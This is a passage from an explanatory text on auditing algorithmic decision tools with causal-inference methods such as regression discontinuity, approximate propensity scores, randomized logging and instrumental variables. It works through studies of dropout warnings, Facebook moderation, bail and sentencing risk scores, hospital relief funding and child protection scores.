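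The school-based model does this well because Wisconsin's districts are heavily segregated by income. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of its dropouts. The researchers warn against assuming the same of places with a different geography, such as New York City. They also admit that the school-based list misses struggling students in good schools. About 10% of the test students were not on it even though the full model estimated their chance of graduating at below 90%.

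The argument holds only if both groups benefit equally from help. The people who need help most may not benefit most, as in the US re-employment program. If students who are far behind gain the most from tutoring, the individual scores are worth having. If those who almost graduate anyway gain the most, the school-based list could be better, since its students have higher attendance and test scores. The cutoff estimate can't show which is true because it covers only students at a single score, and no one in the study received help under the school-based rule. The argument is a good reason to try the cheaper method, particularly as randomized trials of similar warning systems have found little benefit, but it doesn't prove that the two methods work equally well.

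### Deleting and hiding comments on Facebook

A Wisconsin student whose upper figure falls below the cutoff always gets the high-risk label, but on Facebook, crossing a cutoff only makes the platform more likely to act. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2023), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, studied a classifier that scores comments for violence and incitement. If the score passes one threshold, Facebook may hide the comment, so readers see it only if they switch from the default view to one that shows all comments. If the score passes a higher threshold, Facebook may delete the comment. It then also warns the comment's author, and suspends them for a day if they have a recent violation.

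Facebook deletes some comments below the higher threshold because users report them, and other software exempts some comments above it, so the researchers used a fuzzy design, which divides the jump in later behavior by the jump in the share of comments deleted. Their data cover 412 million public comments that US adults posted in English between June and August 2022. In each thread, they took the first comment with a score within 5 percentage points of a threshold and counted the comments that followed. They measured rule-breaking by the number of those later comments that Facebook hid or deleted.

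| Action | Comments already in the thread | Change in later comments (95% interval) | Change in later comments that Facebook hid or deleted (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 20 or fewer | −13.2 (−21.2 to −5.1) | −0.95 (−1.59 to −0.30) |
| Deletion | More than 20 | +43.2 (−83.0 to 169.4) | +2.27 (−3.02 to 7.56) |
| Hiding | 20 or fewer | +0.7 (−1.9 to 3.4) | +0.02 (−0.10 to 0.14) |
| Hiding | More than 20 | −8.9 (−67.4 to 49.6) | +0.29 (−0.49 to 1.06) |

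Deletion had a substantial effect in short threads. Threads just below the deletion threshold received an average of 27.7 further comments, of which Facebook hid or deleted 1.5. When the researchers excluded later comments by the person whose comment Facebook had deleted, the fall in rule-breaking was almost as large, at 0.88 per thread. So most of the change seems to have come from other people, who had no provocative comment to answer.

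Some of this fall reflects shorter conversations. Relative to the averages just below the threshold, deletion cut the number of later comments roughly in half and lowered the share that broke the rules from about 5.4% to 3.8%. People did behave better, but the fall in the raw count overstates the improvement.

The estimates for long threads are much less informative. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues plausibly suggest that one comment matters less when there are many others to read. But the interval includes a fall in rule-breaking three times as large as the one in short threads, so the data can't show that deletion works only early in a conversation.

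In short threads, by contrast, the estimated effect of hiding is precise and close to zero, so hiding comments at the hiding threshold barely changes what people write next. Hiding might still protect readers from seeing threats, which the study didn't measure. An auditor also can't compare the rows of the table to learn what would happen if Facebook deleted everything it now hides, because comments near the hiding threshold have lower scores, and people may respond differently when those disappear. The deletion estimate covers only the additional effect of deleting a comment and warning its author, because a comment just below the deletion threshold is normally hidden already.

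The researchers also tracked the people who wrote the comments. Over the next week, deletion reduced first-time offenders' later violations by 0.12 each, from an average of 0.23 just below the threshold, and their posts and comments by 4.6, from an average of 13. Over 28 days, it reduced violations by 0.19 (0.09 to 0.29) and posts and comments by only 2.0, with an interval from a fall of 10.1 to a rise of 6.1. The researchers conclude that users went back to posting as much as before but broke fewer rules. The evidence for the return to posting is weak, since the 28-day interval easily includes a drop as large as the first week's. The study also counts only violations that Facebook caught, so the measured fall in violations could reflect users learning to word threats in ways the classifier missed.

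Cheng worked at Meta, Facebook's parent company, and West's university lab received gifts from Facebook. The data came from inside the company, and the paper does not give the values of the two thresholds. These are not reasons to dismiss the results, since the checks for bunching and for jumps in behavior before the comment found no problem, and a finding that hiding comments changes little does not flatter Meta. But to check the results, an outside auditor would need the score of every comment, including the deleted ones, and only Meta has those scores.

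### Separating a prediction from a recommendation in Kentucky

Kentucky's 2011 bail law is a bundled treatment that combines a prediction with a recommendation. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) tries to separate their effects. A prediction is an estimate of how likely a defendant is to miss court or be rearrested, and a recommendation is advice on what to do about that risk. The same prediction can support many different recommendations.

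Court staff scored each defendant from 0 to 24 using twelve yes-or-no questions. Scores up to 5 were low risk, 6 to 13 moderate, and 14 or more high. A pretrial officer then telephoned a judge, who might hear the risk level but never the score. From June 8, 2011, the law recommended bail without a money requirement ("lenient bail") for low and moderate cases. Judges could override this recommendation by giving a reason as brief as "flight risk." The scoring formula stayed the same from March 2011 to June 2013, and the study uses more than 130,000 cases from that period.

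The broadest comparison is between the change in the lenient bail rate for low- and moderate-risk cases and the change for high-risk cases, which got no recommendation. Before the law, judges gave lenient bail in 31% of low- and moderate-risk cases. Afterwards, that rate rose by 15 to 16 percentage points relative to high-risk cases, or about 50%.

Albright then looks at the cutoff between 13 and 14 points. After the law took effect, crossing from high to moderate risk raised the chance of lenient bail by 12.7 percentage points. The label also switches from high to moderate at this cutoff, and the share of defendants with a prior felony conviction falls from around 60% to 40%, so an ordinary regression discontinuity would wrongly attribute the whole increase to the recommendation. Both changes were also present before June 2011, when no recommendation existed, and the jump then was 6.5 percentage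 points. Subtracting that from the later jump leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation.

This is a difference-in-discontinuities design. Things other than the recommendation can change at the cutoff, as long as their effect is the same in both periods. The difference in prior felonies meets this requirement, since it was nearly identical before and after. Judges gave lenient bail in 16% of cases with a score of 14, so 6.2 points is an increase of about 40%.

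The labels are more of a problem. Before the law, officers and judges could leave the risk level out of the conversation, and afterwards they had to discuss it. Some of the 6.2 points might therefore come from judges hearing the label for the first time. Let R be the effect of the recommendation, L the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high", F the effect of the difference in prior felonies, and ω the share of cases in which judges already used the risk level. In percentage points,

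$$\text{after: } R+L+F=12.7\qquad\text{before: } \omega L+F=6.5$$

and subtracting gives

$$R=6.2-(1-\omega)L$$

Albright estimates ω using the cutoff between 5 and 6 points, where the label changes from low to moderate but the recommendation stays the same.

| Cutoff | What changes at the cutoff once the law is in force | Jump before the law (points) | Jump after the law (points) | Difference (points) |
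|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 6 | Risk label | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| 13 to 14 | Risk label, recommendation, share with prior felonies | 6.5 | 12.7 | 6.2 |

If every judge used the labels after the law, the earlier jump at the lower cutoff should be ω times the later one, so ω = 7.9/9.9 = 0.80. A lighter record should never make a judge harsher, so F can't be negative. That means 0.80 × L is at most 6.5, so L is at most 8.1. The recommendation's effect is then between 4.6 and 6.2 points, or roughly 30 to 40% of the 16% baseline.

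Most of the drop from 50% to 30–40% comes from looking at marginal cases instead of all low- and moderate-risk cases. Correcting for the labels only lowers the bottom of the range from about 40% to 30%. For cases with exactly 13 points, the broad comparison gives an increase of 10.1 percentage points on a baseline of 18%, compared with 6.2 percentage points from the cutoff. Chance might explain the gap, since less than three months of data precede the law.

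The range of 4.6 to 6.2 points also understates the uncertainty, because it treats all four jumps as exact. The lowest possible effect is 6.2 − 6.5(1 − ω)/ω, where ω is the share of earlier cases in which judges used the labels. If that share were 50% instead of 80%, the lowest possible effect would be about zero. The score is also a whole number, so the fitted lines have to be extended across the gap between 13 and 14, where there are no cases.

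Albright's other test avoids most of these problems. About 7% of cases were misdemeanors in which the defendant scored zero, with no convictions, no missed court dates and no pending charges. Judges could see that these defendants were low risk without being given a label. Yet after the law, the share of these cases with lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points relative to high-risk cases, from a baseline of 66%. This is stronger evidence that the recommendation itself mattered than the calculation at the cutoff, though the estimate still includes the effect of requiring judges to give a reason for ignoring the recommendation.

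### Cover for judges

If a recommendation only repeated the risk level, it should have changed nothing for judges who already knew the level. Albright argues that it changed who gets the blame. Suppose a judge thinks a defendant has a 20% chance of missing court or being rearrested if released, and the judge would face 10 units of criticism if either happened. The expected loss from release is 2. Money bail carries a 50% chance of detention, which the judge counts as a loss of 3 units, so its expected loss is 1.5 and the judge chooses it. If the judge can point to a legal recommendation and the criticism falls to 7 units, the expected loss from release drops to 1.4. Release is then the safer choice for the judge, even though the judge's opinion of the defendant hasn't changed.

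The Kentucky results fit this account, but they also fit others. Judges may have deferred to the legislature, or found it easier not to give a reason. They may also have learned from the law that legislators considered moderate risk low enough for release, which judges could not infer from the label "moderate" because it only ranks defendants. The study does not measure blame. A more direct test would be whether judges facing re-election respond more strongly than other judges.

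Virginia introduced risk scores into felony sentencing in the early 2000s. The tool for sex offenders permitted longer sentences for people with high scores and did not recommend lighter ones for anyone else, yet sentences for sex offenders fell overall. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) proposes a similar explanation, that low scores may have given judges political protection when they were lenient. In interviews, many judges said that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for the judge than locking up someone who wouldn't have.

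An auditor who examines only a tool's predictions will miss the important choice of where to set the cutoff, which changes the recommendations but not the predictions. Kentucky recommended lenient bail for scores below 14, which covered 90% of cases. Albright calculates that recommending it only for scores below 4 would have matched how often judges were already granting it.

### When both sides of the cutoff move

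The Virginia results also show that a cutoff study can mislead someone who wants to know the effect of adopting a tool, because the effect at the cutoff can differ from the overall effect. Nonviolent offenders just below the cutoff, whom the guidelines recommended for alternatives to jail or prison, were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But when Stevenson and Doleac compared eligible with ineligible defendants before and after adoption, they found no net effect on incarceration or sentence length for nonviolent offenders. Judges had become more lenient toward people with low scores and harsher toward people with high ones.

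A cutoff study measures the gap between the groups on either side of the cutoff, but it doesn't show which group changed. In Kentucky, high-risk cases received lenient bail at nearly the same rate before and after the law, so the gap opened because lenient bail became more common for everyone else. The Wisconsin study has no such before-and-after comparison. If counselors took time away from moderate-risk students to help high-risk ones, the jump in graduation would look like a benefit even if the total number of graduates stayed the same.

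Courts in Broward County, Florida, have used COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) describes the standard labels as low for scores up to 4, medium from 5 to 7, and high from 8. In a 2018 working paper, the economist Bo Cowgill looked for jumps at the cutoffs between labels, using data that the news organization ProPublica had collected. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), he found a "non-trivial effect", though it is unclear whether he had corrected a problem in how ProPublica processed the data.

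Cowgill's jumps measure the effect of the labels, whereas *Algorithms in Judges’ Hands*, by Bahl, Topaz and colleagues, examines the effect of introducing COMPAS in Broward County. It compares more than ten thousand court records from before and after the introduction. Judges confined low-risk defendants much less often than comparable defendants in the earlier period, and high-risk defendants much more often. Unlike in Virginia, these changes didn't cancel out. Confinement fell for both Black and white defendants, but the gap between them widened because Black defendants tended to get higher scores. The study can adjust only for what the court records contain, so its findings are open to confounding that a cutoff design avoids.

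## Using the algorithm itself when the auditor can run it

Regression discontinuity compares cases along a single score, but many rules have no such score. A welfare office may require a low income, few savings and a recent job loss. A model built from decision trees may produce only three scores, with nobody close to the cutoff. *Algorithm is Experiment* (Narita and Yata, 2021) develops a method that covers such rules if the auditor can run the algorithm.

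### Why a recommendation is a natural experiment

Let X be the inputs the algorithm uses, Z its recommendation (1 to treat, 0 not to), T the treatment the person then gets, and Y the outcome. A(x) is the probability that the algorithm recommends treatment for someone with inputs x. If the algorithm is deterministic, A(x) is always 0 or 1.

The software has no information about a person except X. Two people with identical inputs therefore have the same chance of a recommendation, however much they differ in ways nobody recorded:

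$$Z\perp\bigl(Y(1),Y(0),T(1),T(0)\bigr)\mid X$$

Here T(1) and T(0) are the treatments a person would get with and without the recommendation. This condition, unconfoundedness, holds for the recommendation because of how the software works. It doesn't hold for the treatment, because a judge or nurse also sees the person, so the method uses variation in the recommendation.

A fixed rule still leaves no overlap, so Narita and Yata look at people with slightly different inputs. They define the approximate propensity score as the average recommendation probability in a shrinking ball around a case:

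$$p^A(x)=\lim_{\delta\to 0}E\bigl[A(x+\delta U)\bigr]$$

U is drawn uniformly from a ball of radius 1 centered at zero, so x + δU is a random point within a distance δ of x. Suppose software flags a patient when two inputs both exceed zero, such as heart rate and blood lactate, each measured relative to its own limit. On a chart with one input on each axis, the flagged patients fill the upper right quadrant. A small circle around a patient well inside that quadrant contains only flagged points, so the score is 1. Well outside the quadrant, the score is 0. On an edge, where one input is zero and the other is positive, half the circle is in the flagged region, so the score is 1/2. At the corner, where both inputs are zero, a quarter of the circle is in the flagged region, so the score is 1/4.

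The data identify the effect of the recommendation only where this score lies strictly between 0 and 1. If it is 1, everyone resembling the patient was flagged, so the records don't show how such patients fare without a flag. If it is between 0 and 1, some close neighbors were flagged and others weren't. Comparing them is fair if average outcomes would otherwise change smoothly with the inputs, which is the continuity assumption extended to several dimensions.

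For a fixed rule, this leaves only patients at the boundary of the flagged region, but the method combines those who are borderline on heart rate with those who are borderline on lactate.

### The procedure

Almost nobody sits exactly on a boundary, so in practice the auditor works with a small fixed δ:

1. Rescale each continuous input to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and choose δ.
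2. For each case, draw many random points from the ball around it, run the algorithm on each point, and average the recommendations. Call the average p.
3. Drop every case for which p is 0 or 1.
4. On the remaining cases, run two-stage least squares with p as a control:

$$T_i=\gamma_0+\gamma_1Z_i+\gamma_2p_i+\nu_i$$
$$Y_i=\beta_0+\beta_1T_i+\beta_2p_i+\varepsilon_i$$

The first equation estimates how much the recommendation shifts treatment, and the second relates outcomes to that shift alone. The coefficient β₁ estimates the average effect of treatment among cases near the boundary whose treatment the recommendation changed, assuming that a recommendation never causes anyone to go without treatment. The control is necessary because patients deeper inside the flagged region are more likely to get a flag and are probably sicker. With a single score, p rises in a straight line across the window,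 and the procedure becomes an ordinary regression discontinuity with the same slope on both sides of the boundary.

Narita and Yata tested the method on simulated data with 100 inputs and 10,000 people. A lottery assigned recommendations to 1% of the people, and a machine-learning model assigned the rest. In the version where effects did not depend on the inputs, the true effect was 0.564. Estimates from the lottery alone had a root mean squared error of 0.372. Adding people near the model's boundary, with δ at 0.05, raised the number of usable cases from 100 to 727 and cut the error to 0.217. With δ at 0.5, the error fell to 0.143, but only 70% of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect. There is no standard automatic way to choose δ, so Narita and Yata recommend reporting results for several values.

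### Relief money for US hospitals

They applied their method to a real government formula with three conditions. In 2020 the US government set aside $10 billion of pandemic relief for "safety net" hospitals. A hospital qualified if its share of low-income patients, by an official measure, was at least 20.2%, its unpaid care cost at least $25,000 per bed, and its profit margin was 3% or less. Payments ranged from $5 million to $50 million. The researchers reconstructed eligibility and payments from public accounts for 2018, so hospitals could not have adjusted their figures in response to the pandemic.

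The main outcome is the number of inpatients with confirmed or suspected COVID-19, totaled over the week starting July 31, 2020. The intervals in the table are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Method | Hospitals | Change in patients per $1 million (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain comparison | 3,532 | 5.58 (4.2 to 6.9) |
| Adjusted for the three inputs | 3,532 | 3.25 (1.5 to 5.0) |
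| Corrected, δ = 0.01 | 73 | −1.03 (−12.1 to 10.0) |
| Corrected, δ = 0.075 | 547 | −4.08 (−13.0 to 4.9) |
| Corrected, δ = 0.1 | 719 | −2.91 (−9.9 to 4.1) |
| Corrected, δ = 0.5 | 1,947 | −0.31 (−2.7 to 2.1) |

Narita and Yata conclude that the money had little or no effect and that the naive estimate of 5.58 comes from selection bias. The evidence for selection bias is stronger. Relief went to hospitals that were already treating more COVID-19 patients, and the estimate remained large and positive even after adjusting for all three inputs. For patients with a laboratory-confirmed infection, the naive estimate was 4.53 and the corrected estimate at δ = 0.1 was −0.03, with an interval from −3.4 to 3.4. Part of the gap might arise because the two estimates cover different sets of hospitals, since those near the boundary were larger than average.

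The claim of no effect is weaker. At the smaller bandwidths, the intervals include sizable gains and losses. The precise estimate at δ = 0.5 fails a basic check, because eligible hospitals in that sample still had profit margins 6 percentage points higher than ineligible ones after the correction. *Algorithm as Experiment* (Narita and Yata, 2024), a revised version of the paper, again reports little effect on hospital activity. But even a precise estimate of zero wouldn't show that the government wasted the money or sent it to the wrong places. A hospital could have spent it on protective equipment or covering its losses, and neither would necessarily bring in more patients.

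### What the auditor has to have

Outsiders could run this analysis because the government published both the formula and the inputs. That is rare for commercial software.

The auditor needs the exact version that was in use on the day of each decision. A hospital that has since retrained its model can supply a working algorithm with the wrong boundary, and the method would then compare patients who were never borderline. If the algorithm is a fixed rule, the auditor can check the version by running it on the stored inputs and seeing whether it reproduces the stored recommendations. This only works if the organization kept the recommendations, including those that staff overrode, as Narita and Yata urge.

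The auditor also needs every input as it stood when the software ran. If a nurse's impression of the patient goes into the score but not into the archive, the recommendation depends on something unrecorded and the argument fails. Some inputs must also be continuous, because the method holds yes-or-no inputs fixed and averages over the others. Kentucky's bail score came from twelve yes-or-no questions, so there is nothing to average over, and every defendant's approximate propensity score would be 0 or 1.

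The auditor may need to run the algorithm many times. The hospital study used 10,000 simulated points for each of about 4,600 hospitals, or about 46 million runs. A laptop can easily handle that when the algorithm only checks three conditions, but it could be expensive if a vendor charges for each query to its model.

Estimating the effect of the treatment requires the same assumption as a fuzzy design, that the recommendation affects the outcome only through the decision under study. Suppose a risk flag leads a judge to detain a defendant, and a prosecutor who sees the same flag offers a harsher plea deal. Two-stage least squares would attribute the plea deal's effect on the outcome to detention. The auditor can avoid this assumption by regressing the outcome directly on the recommendation and p, which estimates the total effect of the recommendation through every route. This estimate may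 be more useful to an overseer deciding whether to change the software.

The method can't estimate the effect of treatment if staff ignore the recommendations. Liu and colleagues describe a trial, published in 2009, in which caseworkers largely ignored a tool that suggested employment programs for job seekers. Staff may also change how they use a tool over time. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines effects by a decision-maker's whole history with the algorithm. It also derives the bias that can arise from treating each case as a separate experiment when people come to over-rely on the algorithm.

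### What "nearby" means for images and text

With three financial ratios, it is fairly clear which hospitals are similar. Narita and Yata also give the example of software that detects disease in a medical image, where each input is the brightness of one pixel. The method still applies in principle. Because it uses cases near any part of the boundary, the number of usable cases doesn't fall sharply as inputs are added, and the simulation error depends on the number of draws, not the number of inputs.

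Points near a patient's X-ray may not represent similar patients. A random point near an X-ray is the same X-ray with faint static over it, which no scanner would produce. If the static sometimes changes the software's answer, p will be between 0 and 1, but the cause may be a quirk of the classifier rather than a borderline patient. Two real X-rays that look alike to a radiologist can also be far apart pixel by pixel because one patient stood slightly to the left. Few patients may then have a close neighbor on the other side of the boundary, so the regression has to compare distant ones.

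Even with ordinary records, the meaning of δ changes with the number of inputs. In a ball of radius 0.5, a random point differs from the center by about 0.22 standard deviations on each of three inputs, but by only about 0.05 on each of 100. Rescaling or duplicating an input also changes who counts as borderline. If the model applies its cutoff to a continuous score, comparing patients by that score is often easier to defend. Text is harder to handle than ordinary records because there is no natural way to measure a small change to a doctor's note in standard deviations.

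The boundary also limits what an auditor can predict about a new policy. Narita, Okumura and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies*, used data from Mercari, an online marketplace that followed a fixed rule for sending coupons, to estimate what would happen if it sent more. With one possible treatment, their formula is

$$V(\text{new})=V(\text{old})+\beta\times(\text{change in the share treated})$$

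where V is the average reward per customer and β is the effect estimated at the boundary. They predicted that the extra revenue would exceed the cost of the extra coupons. The formula assumes that a coupon has the same average effect on every type of customer, which is awkward here, because Mercari chose recipients with a model of who would respond most. For a small expansion the estimate is still reasonable, since the new recipients would be customers just outside the old boundary.

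### Systems that choose at random

Some systems include a real lottery, and then the auditor needs neither neighbors nor continuity. A bandit algorithm learns which option works best by trying the options and watching the results. In one common version, Thompson sampling, the software draws a random guess of each option's payoff from its current estimates and picks the option with the higher guess. If the estimates for options 1 and 0 have means μ₁ and μ₀ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₀, the probability of choosing option 1 is

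$$A(x)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1(x)-\mu_0(x)}{\sqrt{\sigma_0^2(x)+\sigma_1^2(x)}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose a clinic's system expects 72% of patients to keep an appointment after a phone call and 70% after a text message, with a standard deviation of 2 points on each estimate. It will choose the call 76% of the time. Since chance decides who gets the text, the auditor can weight each patient by one over the probability of what that patient received, and recover the average effect for everyone, including patients far from any boundary.

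The system randomizes less as it learns. Once the standard deviations fall to half a point, the clinic's system chooses the call 99.8% of the time, and each patient who gets a text has to represent more than 400 patients. Some bandits don't randomize at all. The "upper confidence bound" version always picks the option with the highest optimistic estimate, so it creates only a boundary where the two options tie.

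Web companies have used deliberate randomness for years. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, recount that Bing shuffled its top-ranked advertisements to learn the effect of position. They also cite a 2011 result that a company can evaluate any policy from a portion of traffic served at random, by keeping only the visits where the random choice matches the one the policy would have made. *Machine Learning as Natural Experiment* (2020) applies related methods to an online clothing store. *Nonparametric identification is not enough, but randomized controlled trials are* (2021) argues that when assignment probabilities have to be estimated, an effect can be identified in theory and still be impossible to estimate well, and that knowing the probabilities avoids this problem. But companies rarely log them, partly because calculating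 them for a large catalog takes a lot of computing power.

### Chatbots and other generated text

Athey and colleagues extend the idea to chatbots, which normally generate each reply partly at random, so each exchange is a tiny experiment on one person. To use this randomness, the auditor needs a record of the reply sent, at least one reply the system could have sent instead, and their relative probabilities.

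In their main example, a language model writes two personalized pitches for a loan, and a coin toss decides which one a potential lender sees. Let V be 1 if the pitch shown is concrete and 0 if it is vague, and let V′ be the same for the pitch not shown. The effect is

$$E[Y\mid V=1,V'=0]-E[Y\mid V=0,V'=1]$$

The model wrote one concrete and one vague pitch for each person in both groups, and the groups differ only in the result of the coin toss. This holds even if the model used private information about each lender to write the pair. A plain comparison of concrete and vague pitches would be confounded, because the model may write concrete pitches mostly for people who already like them.

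The auditor estimates the effect of always sending the more concrete of the two pitches. Concrete pitches may also tell more stories or appeal more to guilt, so the estimate does not isolate the effect of concreteness.

If nobody logged the probabilities, the auditor can estimate them by rerunning the system with the same model version, prompt and temperature (the setting that controls how random the output is). The alternatives have to come from the same random process as the original output, so the auditor can't use a stored runner-up that the system could never have shown.

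This approach would also avoid the problem of distance between texts. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to sort patients' messages into urgent and routine. If an auditor reruns one message 100 times and the model marks it urgent 30 times, that patient had roughly a 30% chance of an urgent label, and the auditor doesn't need to decide what a neighboring message would look like. But if the hospital runs the model at temperature zero, the label will hardly ever vary, leaving no experiment to analyze.

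## Accidents that decided who saw the score

Even if a system makes no random choices, a fault may hide the risk score in some cases. If the fault is unrelated to what those cases contain, an auditor can treat them as if they were chosen almost at random. Economists call such a fault an instrument, meaning something that changes who gets a treatment but doesn't affect the outcome in any other way.

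### What a fault can identify

Suppose a child protection office uses software to score reports of possible abuse, and a fault blanks out some scores at random.

| | Score shown | Score hidden | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff investigate | 50% | 40% | +10 points |
| The child later comes to harm | 12% | 14% | −2 points |

The second row already gives the effect of showing the score, a 2-point fall in harm. This estimate is valid as long as the faults were as good as random, regardless of how showing the score reduced harm.

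To estimate the effect of an investigation, the auditor needs more. Let Z be 1 if the score appeared and 0 if the fault hid it, T be 1 if staff investigated, and Y be 1 if the child came to harm. The estimate is the change in harm divided by the change in investigations:

$$\frac{E[Y\mid Z=1]-E[Y\mid Z=0]}{E[T\mid Z=1]-E[T\mid Z=0]}=\frac{0.12-0.14}{0.50-0.40}=-0.20$$

This is the fuzzy-cutoff ratio with a fault in place of the cutoff. It implies that investigating lowered the risk of harm by 20 percentage points in the cases whose decision the score changed. Imbens (2014), in *Instrumental Variables*, sets out four assumptions behind that reading:

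- Relevance: the fault changes how often staff investigate.
- Independence: the fault is unrelated to how the cases would turn out and to how staff would handle them.
- Exclusion: the score affects harm only by changing whether staff investigate.
- Monotonicity: showing the score never stops an investigation that staff would otherwise have opened.

Under monotonicity, staff investigate 40% of cases with or without the score, leave 50% alone with or without it, and investigate the remaining 10% only if they see it. Under exclusion, the score has no effect on harm in the first 90%. The whole 2-point fall in harm must then come from the last 10%, where harm falls by an average of 20 points. This is the local average treatment effect. According to *Bridging Methodologies* (2024), Imbens and Joshua Angrist introduced the name in a 1994 article. Nobody can list the cases it covers, because when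 staff investigate a case after seeing its score, they might have investigated it without the score too.

Two-stage least squares, the regression method that Narita and Yata used, gives the same number here. It also lets the auditor control for other variables, such as the hour of the day if faults were more common at night.

Accidents that affect few cases rarely produce clear answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in harm from 14% to 12%, the auditor would need about 4,400 cases in each group. Even with unlimited cases where the score appeared, the fault would have to hide the score in about 2,400 others. The ratio is even noisier, as it is with fuzzy cutoffs. In Imbens's main example, an experiment with 2,861 patients, researchers sent randomly chosen doctors a letter encouraging flu vaccination. The letters raised vaccination by 11.9 points and lowered flu-related hospital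 visits by 1.5 points. The implied effect of the vaccine on those visits is −12.5 points, with a 95% interval from about −30 to +5.

### When the score does more than trigger an investigation

Exclusion is usually the hardest assumption to defend. Suppose seeing the score also makes staff more thorough, and that this lowers harm by 2.5 points in the 40% of cases they would have investigated anyway. That lowers harm across all cases by 1 point, half of the total 2-point fall. The extra investigations account for only the other 1 point, so their true effect is −10 points, but the ratio still gives −20. Dividing by a 10-point change in investigations magnifies any such error tenfold. The estimated 2-point effect of showing the score is still correct.

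The data can sometimes reveal the problem. If the score's only effect is to add investigations, the share of all cases that staff investigate and that end in harm can't be lower when the score appears. In the example, greater thoroughness would lower that share by 1 point. But if 12% of the added investigations end in harm, they raise the share by 1.2 points, so it rises overall and the test doesn't detect the problem. Imbens notes that no test detects every violation, even in very large samples.

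Exclusion is easier to believe when the treatment is use of the tool itself. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment at Alibaba in which customer service agents with access to an AI assistant could choose whether to use it. The researchers used random access as an instrument for use. Exclusion is plausible here because an agent who never opens the assistant is unlikely to work differently just because it is available. The paper estimates that using the assistant cut the time agents took to identify a problem by 32.3% and the length of chats by 4.2%, with no detectable effect on whether customers had to try again within three days.

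Monotonicity is hard to assume for risk scores because they are meant to influence decisions in both directions. A high score may start an investigation, and a low one may prevent it. Suppose showing the score starts investigations in 15% of cases, where investigating lowers harm by 16 points, and prevents them in 5%, where investigating would have lowered harm by 8 points. Investigations rise by 10 points and harm falls by 2 (15% of 16 minus 5% of 8). Dividing the change in harm by the change in investigations again gives −20, a larger effect than investigation has in either group. An office that stored the hidden scores could reduce this problem by analyzing high-scoring cases separately, since a high score is unlikely to prevent an investigation. Studies that use reviewer leniency as an instrument have a similar problem.

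Swanson and Hernán (2014) argue in *Think Globally, Act Globally* that monotonicity is implausible in many common settings and that the local effect is not their first choice of estimand. Imbens quotes the economist Angus Deaton, who finds it "hard to make any sense of the LATE". Imbens replies that the local effect is a second-best answer, like the result of a medical trial that happened to enroll only men, and that researchers should report it and admit its limits. His defense is fairly strong for an audit of a risk score, because the cases whose decisions the score changed are the ones its overseer needs to know about. Those cases provide little evidence, however, on whether the office should investigate every report it gets.

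### A score that appeared only in the morning

Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied one such accident in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*. In December 2021, a large county in the western United States gave its child protection teams a risk score from 1 to 20. The model uses 460 facts about a family's history, but none from the new report, to predict whether authorities will remove the child from home within two years. Teams meet for an hour in the morning or afternoon and review up to four reports. They can drop a report, send it for an informal assessment, or order a formal investigation. The software could display the score only in morning sessions because of a limit in the county's case management system.

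The data contain about 129,000 records, one for each child in each report, from October 2020 to September 2023. The researchers planned to compare the change in morning decisions after the launch with the change in afternoon decisions, which would remove any constant difference between the two sessions. The abstract presents the findings as coming from this design. But according to the limitations section, the researchers couldn't use it because unreliable timestamps kept them from telling morning from afternoon sessions throughout the period.

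Without that comparison, the design works only if the time of day was unrelated to the cases and the teams, and it probably wasn't. After the launch, the average risk score was 11 in both sessions, but afternoon teams saw more reports at both extremes. Of the afternoon reports, 30% were very low risk and 18% very high risk, compared with 27% and 16% in the morning. Medical staff made 18% of the afternoon reports and 15% of the morning ones. When a morning team ran out of time, its remaining reports could move to an afternoon team. Staff also signed up for sessions that suited their schedules.

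An appendix gives estimates of the effect of having the score available, using about 22,800 records that identify the supervisor. The intervals here come from the published standard errors.

| Decision | Score not available | Score available | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any follow-up | 47.3% | 43.7% | −3.6 (−5.8 to −1.4) |
| Informal assessment | 33.1% | 29.7% | −3.4 (−5.4 to −1.4) |
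| Formal investigation | 14.2% | 13.9% | −0.3 (−1.7 to 1.1) |

After adjustment for the supervisor, the date and the details of the report, the score's availability lowered follow-up of very-low-risk reports by 3.7 points (−8.2 to 0.8). The same model implies a rise of 4.8 points for high-risk reports. A useful score might well produce that pattern, but the raw figures for 12,243 records after the launch point the other way, with follow-up in 48% of morning cases and 37% of afternoon cases. The paper doesn't reconcile the two results. The table also doesn't fit the abstract's claim that the score moved cases toward the less intrusive track, since nearly all of the fall is in informal assessments.

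The paper's main tables compare cases by whether staff used the score. Staff chose when to use it, so these comparisons are again open to selection bias. In one table, the rate of new reports about the same child within two years is 3.2 points lower when staff used the tool. In another, the rate is higher, at 56% with the tool and 51% without it. Haim and Vaithianathan describe a two-stage analysis with availability as an instrument for use, but they report no estimates from it.

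The study is therefore weak evidence about the score's effects, though the accident might have been informative if the timestamps had been reliable. A randomized field experiment with a similar tool, covered later with the other trials, provides better evidence.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

The child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a score from 1 to 20 in August 2016. Some database queries then wrongly returned zeros for facts about a family, so staff sometimes saw a different score from the one the model should have produced. Most of the errors were small.

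De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, analyzed 11,802 reports. When the displayed score was 11 to 15, staff sent almost 60% of reports for investigation if the correct score was higher, and about 30% if it was not. A report is flagged when the predicted risk of removal from home is high, and staff then need a supervisor's approval to drop the report. Staff sent 66% of flagged reports for investigation, but only 57% of those flagged by mistake.

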